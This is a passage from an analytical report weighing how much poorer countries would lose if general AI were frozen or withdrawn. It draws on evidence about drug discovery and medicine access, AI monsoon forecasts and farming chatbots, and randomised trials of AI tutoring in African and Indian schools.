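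AI can help spend the available money well. Anthropic is working with the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, to make the institute's forecasts usable by people who are not modelling specialists. These forecasts guide where malaria and tuberculosis treatments go. Better targeting could save lives with existing medicines, without waiting for a clinical trial.

### Why companies neglect the diseases of the poor

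A company recovers the cost of research through sales, so it has little reason to develop a drug for people who cannot pay much. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop, including the cost of failed candidates, with $300 million spent on discovery and laboratory work and $700 million on trials. If it treats a million people a year at $20 each, ten years of sales bring in $200 million, before subtracting the cost of making it. AI that cut the cost of discovery and laboratory work by 90% would lower the total to $730 million, but the company would still lose more than $500 million.

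Antibiotics also have small sales, even in rich countries, because patients take them for only a few days and doctors hold new ones in reserve to slow the spread of resistance. DHInsights, a health news site, warns that breakthroughs may never reach patients without "pull" incentives, such as a guaranteed government purchase or a reward for bringing a drug to market. In MIT IMES's *Using AI to accelerate the discovery and design of therapeutic drugs*, James Collins, a biologist at MIT, explains that he co-founded a non-profit, Phare Bio, to take promising antibiotics from the laboratory towards the clinic.

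Cheaper research makes a bigger difference to charities and universities, which do not need a profit but have fixed budgets. The AI tool dd4gh is free for eligible researchers working on malaria, tuberculosis and neglected tropical diseases, according to TechInformed. Caroline Maina, a doctoral student in Cape Town, says in *New Open Source AI Platform Aims to Accelerate Malaria Drug Discovery* (Cullinan, 2026) that scientists in places with few resources often cannot afford a licence for other AI tools. More scientists can now look for candidate drugs, but somebody must still pay for the trials. *Can We Win the Malaria Arms Race?* (Anderson, 2026) describes funding for malaria as collapsing while drug resistance spreads across Africa.

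AI could therefore help more by finding better drug candidates than by making discovery cheaper. In the example above, suppose the $700 million pays for trials of ten candidates at $70 million each, and one succeeds. If AI doubled the success rate to one in five, trials would cost $350 million per successful drug. The $350 million saved is more than the entire $300 million cost of discovery and laboratory work. Success in mice is poor evidence that AI has raised the success rate, because many drugs that work in mice fail in people.

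Poorer countries would also gain from research aimed at rich patients. Heart disease, cancer and diabetes kill many people in poorer countries too, and companies have a commercial reason to work on them. A ban that slowed this research would also harm poorer countries, but usually later, because many patients there get a new medicine only when its price falls.

### How long poorer countries have waited

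HIV treatment is the standard example of a deadly delay. In 1996, doctors in rich countries began to treat HIV with combinations of drugs that made a fatal infection manageable, at a cost of more than $10,000 a year. In 2001, the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for about $350 a year. Yet at the end of 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were on treatment, roughly 2% of those who needed it. Large international funds then paid for a rapid expansion. Half of all people with HIV worldwide were on treatment by about 2016, 20 years after doctors in rich countries began using it.

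Poorer countries waited years for the first pneumococcal conjugate vaccine, which protects children against a leading cause of pneumonia and meningitis. The United States licensed it in February 2000. Rwanda became the first low-income country to give it to children nationwide in 2009, and India did not begin until 2017. The delay was much shorter for an improved version, which US regulators licensed in February 2010 and Nicaragua started using that December. Donors had promised $1.5 billion to manufacturers that supplied poorer countries at a low price, which gave companies a reason to build enough capacity in advance.

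Manufacturers of the malaria vaccines had no rich market to supply first. *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (WHO, 2025) reports that 24 countries introduced the vaccines within about four years of WHO's 2021 recommendation. *World Malaria Day 2026* (WHO, 2026) puts the number at 25 and says these countries' programmes aim to protect 10 million children a year.

A new product can reach its first poorer country within a year if someone has arranged the money, but it can take 20 years to reach half of the people who need it. Amodei's guess of five to ten years is possible for a vaccine with committed donors, but optimistic for a treatment that patients must take for life or that requires a diagnosis first.

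### What a ban would delay

A ban would hardly affect medicines due in the next few years, because they are already in trials. One example is MK-7602, a new class of malaria drug that blocks two of the parasite's enzymes and stops it from passing to mosquitoes. *MK-7602* (2025) reports that clinical evaluation is under way. A five-year freeze might therefore cause few deaths while it lasted, even if it delayed medicines that would have arrived in the 2040s.

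Dd4gh and the antibiotic models are narrow, so chemists could keep them under either kind of ban, but a withdrawal would stop chemists from using general agents to run them. It would also stop Anthropic's work with the Gates Foundation. That work will use Claude to screen possible polio vaccines and to look for treatments for human papillomavirus (HPV) and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. HPV causes about 350,000 deaths a year, 90% of them in poorer countries. Rich countries have vaccinated girls against it since 2006, which suggests that preventing many of the future deaths depends more on delivering existing vaccines than on discovering new medicines.

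Under a freeze, scientists would keep today's AI agents but lose the systems Amodei's forecast depends on. Aguirre's narrower ban would rule out those systems too. No one knows how long this would delay new medicines and vaccines. The delay might be decades if Amodei is right, or a year or two if trials and money set the pace.

### A delayed tuberculosis treatment

Tuberculosis can show how such a delay leads to deaths. Deaths from the disease fell by 35% between 2015 and 2025, or about 4% a year. In a hypothetical scenario, they keep falling at that rate from 1.13 million in 2025. General AI would help produce a new treatment that regulators approve in 2035 if there were no ban, and approval would come ten years later under a ban.

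The calculation needs three more assumptions. Efficacy is the share of deaths that the treatment prevents among the people who receive it, beyond what existing drugs achieve. Coverage is the share of people at risk of dying who receive it. The access delay is the time from approval until it reaches them. For simplicity, coverage jumps from zero to its full level when the access delay ends.

**deaths attributed to the ban = efficacy × coverage × tuberculosis deaths expected in the years when people lack the treatment because of the ban**

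In the central case, the treatment reaches patients in 2045 without the ban and in 2055 with it. About 4.19 million people would die of tuberculosis in those ten years if no new treatment arrived. With efficacy and coverage both at 50%, the treatment would save a quarter of them, or 1.05 million.

| Case | Efficacy | Coverage | Access delay | Research delay from the ban | Deaths attributed to the ban |
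|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 50% | 50% | 10 years | 10 years | 1.05 million |
| More effective treatment | 80% | 50% | 10 years | 10 years | 1.67 million |
| Low coverage | 50% | 20% | 10 years | 10 years | 0.42 million |
| Immediate access | 50% | 50% | None | 10 years | 1.57 million |
| Access as slow as for HIV treatment | 50% | 50% | 20 years | 10 years | 0.70 million |
| Short research delay | 50% | 50% | 10 years | 5 years | 0.58 million |
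| Research delay based on Amodei's forecast | 50% | 50% | 10 years | 45 years | 2.62 million |

The last row assumes that AI would have produced 50 years of progress in five and that the ban lasts long enough to prevent all of that speedup.

A longer access delay lowers the number of deaths attributed to the ban only because tuberculosis deaths are declining, which leaves fewer to prevent when the treatment arrives. The access delay postpones the treatment equally with or without the ban. If deaths stayed at 1.13 million a year, for example because donors kept cutting their funding, the ten-year research delay would therefore lead to 2.8 million more deaths however long the access delay was.

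The estimate also depends on the end date. If the count stopped in 2050, it would be about 680,000 deaths in the central case and none in the case with a 20-year access delay.

Delays in delivering a treatment can cause as many deaths as delays in developing it. Even without a ban, the ten-year access delay in the central case would cause 1.57 million deaths, because patients would go without an approved treatment from 2035 to 2044. If a ban came with enough money to remove that delay for the treatment approved in 2045, patients would get it that year, as they would without the ban, and the ban would cause no extra tuberculosis deaths in this example.

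The table also treats the AI-assisted breakthrough as certain. If general AI had only a one-in-four chance of bringing such a treatment ten years sooner, the expected loss in the central case would be about 260,000 deaths, but no one can estimate that probability from a trial or the historical record.

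## Weather forecasts and advice for farmers

Farming employs more than half of all workers in low-income countries. Across poorer countries as a whole, it employs about 40% of workers but produces only about 20% of GDP, according to *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025). The average farm worker therefore produces little more than a third as much as the average worker elsewhere in the economy. A tool that raised farm output by 5% would add only about 1% to GDP, but much of that would go to people poorer than average.

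Weather forecasts from narrow AI already help farmers decide when to plant, and chatbots built on general AI can answer their questions about almost anything else. So far, researchers have much better evidence on forecasts than on chatbots.

### How AI forecasts the monsoon

Farmers without irrigation have to judge when the rainy season has really begun. If they sow after an early shower and two dry weeks follow, the seedlings may die, and the farmers would have to pay to sow again. If they wait too long, the crop has less time to grow.

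Conventional forecasts come from models that solve the physical equations for air, heat and moisture, usually on a supercomputer. Developers instead train an AI weather model on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. The model forecasts the coming days by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. Training takes a lot of computing, but each forecast takes very little. Pedram Hassanzadeh of the University of Chicago's Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative says trained models can run 100,000 times faster than physical ones, even on a laptop. A poor country's weather service can therefore afford to run its own.

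AI weather models alone cannot yet predict the start of the monsoon well. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) defines the start as the first five-day wet spell that is not followed by a ten-day dry spell within 30 days. To forecast it 15 days ahead, a model would have to predict rainfall 45 days ahead, which current AI cannot do. The researchers therefore combined two AI models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS, with 124 years of Indian rain-gauge records.

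The records help because they show what a farmer could already work out without a forecast. In one region, the monsoon starts in the week after 26 June in about 9% of years. But if it has not started by 26 June, the chance that it will start that week is 42%. A forecast is useful to farmers only if it is more accurate than that estimate.

In tests on 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast's errors one week ahead were about 15% smaller than those of the rain-gauge method, on a score that squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The advantage shrank in longer-range forecasts but lasted out to four weeks. NeuralGCM alone did worse than the rain-gauge method on some measures at longer range, so the researchers decided not to send farmers forecasts from NeuralGCM alone.

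### India's forecasts in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent the combined forecasts each week to 38 million farmers in 13 states. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. The forecasts predicted this dry period, which could have ruined crops that farmers sowed because the monsoon had arrived early. The forecasts covered 28 areas, each about 200 km across. In seven of these, the rains had already started, by the researchers' definition, before the ministry sent the first message.

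Agri Times reports that 31% to 52% of farmers in telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar said they had adjusted their planting decisions. Such surveys cannot show how many would have done so anyway.

The India Meteorological Department launched its own AI monsoon forecasting system in May 2026. It covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of a district) in 15 states and one union territory, and issues new forecasts every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*). A minister put its margin of error at about four days, according to Outlook Business.

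The 2026 monsoon was late and weak. The department's forecast for Kerala, where the monsoon first arrives, missed by about five days more than its stated margin, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026). Srivastava's *43% Less Rain* (2026) reported that rainfall in late June was 43% below normal. The Kerala miss is poor evidence about the block forecasts, because the monsoon's arrival date there correlates little with when the rains start elsewhere in India. Aitken and colleagues' results for 2025 suggest that local forecasts help most in unusual years, when historical averages are misleading.

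The Chicago group has since begun similar work with Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Chile, according to *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*.

### A trial of monsoon forecasts

Burlig and colleagues tested whether an early forecast makes farmers better off. In 2022, they randomly divided 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana into three groups. They offered farmers a forecast in 100 villages, insurance against a late monsoon in 50, and neither in the other 100. They surveyed about five farmers in each village before planting and after the harvest.

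The forecast came from Germany's Potsdam Institute, not from the AI models that India used in 2025. It arrived about 40 days before the monsoon and had been right to within a week in 37 of the previous 50 years. The trial therefore measures the value of a good early forecast, however it is made. The AI forecasts give farmers at most four weeks' notice, which leaves less time to rent land or change crops.

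The forecast correctly predicted an average monsoon. This was bad news for farmers who had expected early rains and a long season, and good news for those who had expected late rains. The researchers split farmers into thirds by what they had expected, and compared each third with farmers who had similar expectations in villages without forecasts.

| Effect of the forecast | Farmers who expected early rains | Farmers who expected average rains | Farmers who expected late rains |
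|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% | −3% | +21% |
| Spending on seed, fertiliser, labour and other inputs | −9% | −4% | +31% |
| Farm profit for the season | −$401 | −$119 | −$65 |
| Farm profit, excluding farmers with flood losses | −$341 | −$96 | +$498 |

Farmers clearly acted on the forecast. Those with good news were also 17 percentage points more likely to grow a cash crop. But profits did not measurably rise. All three profit estimates for the full sample are negative, and chance could explain any of the profit figures in the table. July floods hit many villages, and farmers who had planted more had more to lose. The pattern is more encouraging without the flooded farmers, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and it drops more than half the sample.

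The evidence for a benefit comes from household spending. Families offered the forecast spent 7% more on food, or $0.87 more per person over 30 days, with a 95% interval from about $0.05 to $1.69. If that lasted all year, a family of five would eat about $52 more food. But the interval is wide, and the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the five measures of well-being tested. An index combining the five rose by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much households typically differ), which was just large enough to be statistically significant.

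One season's profits are a poor test of a forecast. Aitken and colleagues point out that a cautious farmer might respond to a risk of drought by buying hardy seed that yields less in a normal year. If the drought does not come, the farmer earns less but was still right to buy protection. Rosenzweig and Udry (2013) found in *Forecasting Profitability* that farmers who use skilled forecasts earn higher profits on average but their profits vary more, so researchers would need many seasons to measure the gain.

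Forecasts cost so little that even a small benefit would justify them. The Innovation Commission's *Digital Agriculture* (2023) estimates that obtaining forecasts at scale could cost well under $0.10 per farmer over five years, excluding the cost of designing and sending messages. It also estimates, from a trial in Benin, that next-day forecasts sent by text have a gross benefit of $104 to $356 per farmer per year. That is several times the food gain in Telangana, and assuming the same benefit elsewhere would be risky.

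### Chatbots that answer by voice

A text message gives every farmer in an area the same forecast, but the best response depends on the farm. A farmer with irrigation can risk sowing before a dry spell, while a neighbour who relies on rain may do better to wait. Government advisers (extension agents) can discuss these choices in person, but India has fewer than one for every 750 farmers and Kenya fewer than one for every 1,000. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures and describes five chatbots built to fill the gap in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. One is Farmer.Chat, from the non-profit Digital Green.

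Suppose a bean farmer in Kenya's Embu County phones one of these services and asks in Swahili when to plant. One model turns her speech into text and another translates it into English. The software identifies the crop, classifies the question as weather-dependent and fetches a forecast. A large language model then finds the relevant passages in a library of farming advice and writes an answer based on them. Two more models translate the answer and read it aloud, and she hears it five to eight seconds after asking.

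Each step can introduce an error. If the speech recognition, the two translations and the answer were each right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, she would hear a correct answer only 81% of the time. Collis and colleagues found that languages with little training data were a particular problem. An answer can also be correct but too vague to use. The Rockefeller Foundation contrasts advice to apply fertiliser with advice to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare in two doses.

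Most evidence on how well the chatbots work comes from user surveys. In a survey of more than 800 farmers, most were satisfied, but a third said the information was not easy to understand, and less-educated farmers were more likely to say so. The share is probably higher among farmers in general, since 30% of those surveyed had a degree or other higher qualification. In *Pezego-HITL* (2026), a survey of 36 farmers in Ghana, respondents said they trusted an AI answer much more if they knew an extension officer had checked it. Having officers check every answer would make a service safer but limit its reach, because officers are scarce.

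Digital Green hopes to reach 5 million farmers and raise their incomes by 30% by 2028, according to the Agency Fund's *Digital Green*. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* puts the average cost of 15 digital advice services in 2021 at $1.75 per farmer per year. Those services predate today's chatbots, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of chatbot advice.

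No trial has yet shown whether a farming chatbot raises yields or profits. The first good evidence should come from a trial of Farmer.Chat in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, described in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025). Researchers are helping farmers install the app in half of the villages, chosen at random, and plan to follow 3,000 farmers over two seasons. The trial runs until March 2027, and its main outcomes are farmers' use of advice, their knowledge and methods, and their say in decisions. Production and income are secondary outcomes, so the trial may show clearly that farmers learn more but leave the effect on income uncertain.

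### Text messages and videos

Plain text messages need no AI, and researchers have tested them far more thoroughly. Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and co-authors evaluated six text-message programmes that reached more than 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. AgriFocus Africa's *Harnessing the benefits of digital agriculture for smallholder farmers in East Africa* describes the effects as modest but extremely cheap. Across the six trials, the messages raised the odds that a farmer followed the advice, for example by buying lime for acidic soil, by about 22%. If 10% of farmers would have followed the advice anyway, the messages raise that share to about 12%, or one extra farmer for about every 50 who get them. At an assumed $0.05 per farmer messaged, each extra farmer who follows the advice would cost about $2.60. In a 2019 review, Fabregas, Kremer and Frank Schilbach estimated that advice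 by mobile phone raises yields by about 4% on average.

Before it built a chatbot, Digital Green trained local people to make and show videos about better farming methods. J-PAL's *Video-based support for small-scale farmers around the world* reports that in a randomised trial in Bihar, farmers' extra profit was about 16 times the extra cost of using videos. Another team estimated that videos cost $3.50 for each farmer who adopted a new practice, compared with $35 for traditional visits. If a chatbot cost $1.75 per user, half of its users would have to adopt a new practice for it to match the videos' cost per adopting farmer.

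Advice by text or video doesn't work everywhere. Devex lists texts in India and videos in Burkina Faso among services with limited effects. Farmers also can't use either to ask about a problem nobody foresaw, such as an unfamiliar pest. So a chatbot could help much more than a text, but a 30% rise in income would be far larger than the gains found in trials of simpler phone advice.

### Do farmers lack advice or money?

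The chatbot survey gives some support to the objection that farmers lack credit, fertiliser or buyers more than advice. Among farmers who had not applied the advice they received, half said this was because they lacked money or could not get inputs.

In the Telangana trial, however, farmers who got good news from the forecast raised their spending by 31% without any loan from the researchers, so many of them could find money once they believed it would pay off. Burlig and colleagues also compare their 0.06 gain in well-being with gains in other trials of 0.02 from emergency loans in Bangladesh and 0.11 from access to irrigation in Rwanda. On these figures, a forecast did more good than credit and about half as much as a costly irrigation scheme, although the countries and the measures differ.

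Fear of a bad season also keeps farmers from investing more. In the villages offered insurance against a late monsoon, farmers who expected early or average rains invested more once insured, but those who expected late rains did not. They might have done so if a forecast had corrected their pessimism, so forecasts and insurance could work better together.

The objection is therefore stronger against advice that requires farmers to buy something extra. Advice to apply 120 kg of urea is useless to a farmer who cannot afford it, but advice on when to sow helps farmers make better use of seed and labour they would pay for anyway. Forecasts mostly help with decisions like when to sow, whereas many chatbot answers involve buying something.

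Farmers could also gain less than they do in trials if millions of them harvest more and prices fall. People who buy food would then get some of the benefit. Burlig and colleagues worked with too few farmers in each village to affect prices, so their trial couldn't measure this effect.

### New crop varieties

Plant breeders cross two varieties, grow the offspring and keep the best, usually over many generations. Narrow AI can speed this up by using a seedling's DNA to predict the adult plant's yield, so breeders can discard most seedlings without waiting for a harvest. Both kinds of ban would allow it. General agents could help breeders plan crosses and analyse results, but breeders would still have to test new varieties in farmers' conditions over several seasons, and seed companies would still have to multiply the seed. Many farmers still plant varieties that breeders released decades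 ago. As with new medicines, a long freeze might delay some valuable inventions, but nobody yet knows by how much.

### The loss in farming

If general AI were withdrawn, farmers would still have AI forecasts and narrow tools such as the crop-disease app Nuru. Services that lost their chatbots could use texts, videos and recorded messages instead. One of the five teams that Collis and colleagues describe built its chatbot on an older telephone service, which could probably continue in a simpler form.

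The table estimates the retained share for farming. The full gain is how much better off farmers would be with a chatbot that also passed on AI forecasts than with no AI. Every figure is a guess informed by the evidence on forecasts and simple advice.

| Case | Part of the full gain that comes from forecasts | Forecast gain retained | Advice gain retained | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 90% | 30% | **48%** |
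| Central | 50% | 95% | 50% | **73%** |
| High | 70% | 100% | 80% | **94%** |

In the low case, chatbots are much better than texts because farmers can describe their own problems. In the high case, chatbots add little because farmers can't afford to act on most of the extra advice. The forecast gain falls slightly in the low and central cases because some farmers would need a chatbot to work out what a forecast means for their crop. If the full gain were worth $100 a year to a farm, a withdrawal would cost it about $27 a year in the central case, with a range of $6 to $52. If the Kenyan trial finds that Farmer.Chat raises incomes by close to 30%, even the low case may overstate how much of the gain farmers would keep.

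The retained share depends heavily on whether forecasts are included. Leaving them out would lower the share to the figures in the advice column but would hardly change the loss in dollars, because farmers would keep nearly all of the gain from forecasts.

The estimate also assumes that a withdrawal would ban every chatbot built on a general model. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) describes Krishi Sathi, a Hindi and English voice chatbot trained further on Indian farming data. If regulators treated such a system as narrow because of its purpose, farmers would keep most of the gain from advice too.

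Farmers would lose almost nothing at first under a freeze. Existing chatbots would remain available, and developers could keep improving weather models, speech recognition and translation, which are all narrow. They could also improve the information chatbots draw on. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026), for example, combines a small open-weight model with software that simulates how a crop grows, although its developers have tested it only on simulated maize seasons. After ten years of a freeze, farmers might lose between 5% and 15% of the full gain, which is again a guess. The loss would fall mainly on farmers whose languages today's general models handle badly, and on those with problems that only a more capable model could diagnose.

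## Tutoring and teaching

Schools in poorer countries are short of good teachers. One-to-one tutoring is among the most effective ways to help a pupil who has fallen behind, but few families or governments there can afford it. General AI can tutor pupils cheaply and help teachers prepare lessons.

The evidence on tutoring is better than the evidence on farming, because several randomised trials have measured test scores. Pupils generally learned more when they used an AI tutor under a teacher's supervision. But software without a language model has produced gains of a similar size, so pupils might lose much less under a ban than the trials suggest.

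### How researchers measure learning

Researchers report learning gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If the average score is 50 and the SD is 20, a programme that raises the average to 55 has an effect of 0.25 SD, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of education trials in poorer countries in which the median effect was 0.10 SD, so 0.25 SD is a large gain.

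Researchers often convert these effects into years of schooling. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the usual conversion to a World Bank estimate that a year of school in poorer countries raises literacy by 0.15 to 0.21 SD. At that rate, 0.10 SD equals six to eight months of school and 0.25 SD equals 14 to 20 months.

Converting test-score gains into years of schooling makes them sound larger than they are. Pupils in many of these schools learn little in a year, so a modest improvement converts into a long period of schooling, but a pupil who does better on six weeks of grammar has not covered 18 months of the curriculum. Researchers also convert inconsistently. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, equate their own effect of 0.36 SD with about one extra year, but quote an earlier programme's 0.28 SD as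 a year and a half.

The timing and content of the test matter too. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of research on language-model tutors, concludes that they can, under some conditions, but warns against treating a test straight after the lessons as equivalent to a later test or to one on unpractised material. The main African trials tested pupils at the end of the programme, so they cannot show how long the gains last.

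### After-school tutoring in Nigeria

De Simone and colleagues, a World Bank team, tested Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, at nine state secondary schools in Benin City, the capital of Edo State. From the first-year senior pupils who volunteered, they chose 657 by lottery who could attend twelve 90-minute English sessions after school in June and July 2024. The other 671 got no extra lessons. Pupils worked in pairs at a computer, starting with a prompt to make the chatbot act as a tutor. Teachers walked around to keep them on task but did not teach.

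Winning the lottery raised English scores by 0.24 standard deviations (SD). It also raised scores on the schools' ordinary English exam by 0.21 SD. That exam covered the whole year's work, so the gain extended beyond the topics in the sessions.

The biggest weakness is that only 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the final test. If different kinds of pupils missed the test in each group, the comparison is biased, although the effect stayed positive when the researchers corrected for this. Excluding one large girls' school cut the effect on the whole test, which included questions on AI and digital skills, from 0.31 to 0.16 SD.

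The trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the 18 extra hours of supervised English, so the 0.24 SD is best treated as the effect of the whole program. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time with teachers explains much, because human tutoring tends to have little effect in large groups. They suggest that a future trial separate the two effects by adding a group tutored by teachers without technology.

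They also project that a full school year would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD, depending on attendance. They multiply the gain per session by the number of sessions, which would be right only if pupils stayed interested in the chatbot and learned as much from the last session as from the first. The top of the range exceeds even the 2 SD that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported for human tutoring in 1984, so the projection deserves little weight.

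### A mathematics tutor in Ghana

Rori is a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, built by the school network Rising Academies. It has more than 500 short lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions, and gives pupils who are stuck a hint and then a worked solution. Language models help it interpret answers and hold a conversation, but much of Rori could run without general AI.

Henkel and colleagues tested Rori in 11 of the network's schools, randomly choosing five to use it. Pupils in those five schools had two 30-minute sessions a week on a shared phone during study periods. Over about eight months in 2023, their scores on a 35-mark test rose by 5.1 marks, compared with 2.1 in the other schools. The difference is 0.36 SD. Rori's marginal cost was about $5 per pupil per year.

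That result is less certain than it looks. A quarter of the pupils missed the second test. The researchers also analysed the remaining 477 as if pupils had been randomised individually, although whole schools had been randomised and pupils in the same school tend to resemble one another. A rough correction, using the within-school similarity the team later reported, gives a 95% interval from about zero to 0.7 SD.

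Rori also gave pupils an extra hour of mathematics practice a week. Staff made frequent monitoring visits during the earlier evaluation, according to *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024), a trial entry in the public AEA RCT Registry. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a planned trial in 45 schools with about 8,100 pupils, which should show whether Rori works in different types of school.

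### Lessons with Gemini in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a report by Google and the organisation Fab AI, provides the best evidence that extra time does not explain the gains. It describes a trial with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 48 mathematics classes at 12 government-supported schools. The trial randomly assigned half of the classes to use Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks in late 2025. Gemini ran in a mode designed to ask guiding questions instead of giving answers. Classes with Gemini had no more mathematics lessons than the others, and all the teachers received the same training.

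Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google sells Gemini, but an outside company wrote and scored the tests without knowing which classes had used it. The effect still includes more than the AI, because pupils worked in pairs, teachers followed a set lesson structure, and each school had a full-time monitor who charged the tablets and fixed faults.

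Gains also varied widely around the average. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 pupils did slightly worse than those taught normally. A pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one standard deviation below it gained about 0.05 SD. Stronger pupils also gained more in Nigeria. AI tutors may therefore be least helpful to the children who are furthest behind.

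Another trial, in the Indian state of Rajasthan, should help isolate the effect of AI. The AEA RCT Registry's *Teacher-Mediated Generative AI use and Student Learning* (2026) describes how teachers used a customised GPT on classroom smartboards to revise mathematics and science, while other schools did the same revision without it. The researchers have finished collecting data but have not posted results.

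### When a chatbot weakens learning

Pupils who use a chatbot without restrictions can end up learning less. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a version of GPT-4 much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version designed to tutor them, and some without AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that pupils who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse once they lost access than pupils who had practised without AI. Those who used the ordinary version seem to have relied on it for answers instead of working problems out. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm.

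In Sierra Leone, pupils using Gemini's tutoring mode were mostly trying to get answers in 5% of their conversations by volume, down from 25% in the first week. But a pupil doing homework alone on a phone has no teacher present and usually has an unrestricted chatbot. Since schoolwork is one of the main uses of general AI in poorer countries, the gain across all pupils could be much smaller than in supervised trials. Withdrawing general AI would end the useful tutoring but also prevent some of the harm.

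### Alternatives that a ban would permit

Mindspark is software from India that tests what each pupil can do and chooses exercises from a large question bank, making them harder or easier as the pupil answers. It worked for years without a language model, so it would be allowed even if general AI already in use were withdrawn. Karthik Muralidharan, Abhijeet Singh and Alejandro Ganimian tested it at after-school centres in Delhi, where the programme raised scores by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi in 4.5 months. Pupils also spent half of each session with a teaching assistant, so, as in the Nigerian trial, the gains can't be credited to the software alone.

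Adaptive software has also worked on a large scale during school hours. EducationWorld reports on a trial led by the economist Michael Kremer with 14,000 pupils in 120 government schools in Andhra Pradesh. Pupils who had the software learned about 2.3 times as much as those who did not. Unacademy's *Personalised software doubled learning rates in Andhra govt schools* reports that the software replaced two mathematics lessons a week, so pupils had no extra teaching time. They used it for an average of 35 hours over 17 months.

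Teaching by level needs no AI. For part of the day, schools group children by what they can do instead of by age, and teach them basic reading and arithmetic. In an Indian trial by Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues, the education charity Pratham placed young women from the community in government schools to teach children who had fallen behind. By the second year, average scores had risen by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly because the weakest pupils improved. A year after the programme ended, the gain had faded to about 0.10 standard deviations.

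| Programme | Technology | Length | Effect | Cost per pupil | Extra lesson or practice time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, Nigeria | General AI | 6 weeks | 0.24 SD in English | $48, or $9 marginal | Yes |
| Rori, Ghana | Fixed lessons with language models | 8 months | 0.36 SD in mathematics | About $5 a year, marginal | Yes |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone | General AI | 8 weeks | 0.26 SD in mathematics | – | No |
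| Mindspark, Delhi | Adaptive software | 4.5 months | 0.37 SD in mathematics, 0.23 in Hindi | About $15 a month | Yes |
| Adaptive software, Andhra Pradesh | Adaptive software | 17 months | 2.3 times the usual gain in mathematics | $20–25 a year | No |
| Teaching by level, India | None | 2 years | 0.28 SD | About $2.25 a year | No, but an extra teacher |

The Andhra Pradesh cost comes from Vajiram and Ravi's *Adaptive Learning in Andhra Pradesh Shows Significant Gains*. Marginal costs leave out expenses such as writing the lessons, so they understate what a ministry starting from nothing would pay. De Simone and colleagues put a full year of the Nigerian programme at $124 per pupil. The figure for teaching by level reflects Indian wages in the early 2000s. Even so, general AI has no clear advantage over the alternatives in effect or cost.

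### What a language model adds

Trials in the United States test what a language model adds more directly than crude comparisons of effects across countries. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, randomly assigned more than 6,000 pupils to use the same mathematics practice software with or without help from a language model. The AI helped pupils recover from mistakes, but they worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. On a test a week later, the clearest benefit was only marginally significant and appeared mainly on practised material, among pupils who had to master each step before moving on.

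*One Click Away* reports on a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee schools. Khanmigo and the accompanying exercises raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about the same as Khan Academy's exercises have achieved without AI.

These results may understate what a language model would add in a Nigerian or Ghanaian school, where a confused pupil is less likely to find a teacher who can help. Mathematics also suits adaptive software, because a computer can easily mark the answers. A chatbot may have a greater advantage in writing and spoken English, or in subjects that have no question bank in the pupil's language.

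### Help for teachers

General AI can also reach pupils through their teachers, which requires far fewer devices. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) describes an ongoing trial of ShaIA, a tool that uses a language model to help mathematics teachers in low-income parts of Bogotá plan lessons for mixed-ability classes. The teachers also get workshops, webinars and school visits, so the trial cannot isolate the tool's effect.

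In preliminary results, the estimated gain was about 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.4 in a comparison that relies on very few schools. The data were collected only about three months into the trial, from 29 of its 158 schools, and the researchers did not choose those 29 at random. Results from the full school year will be much more informative.

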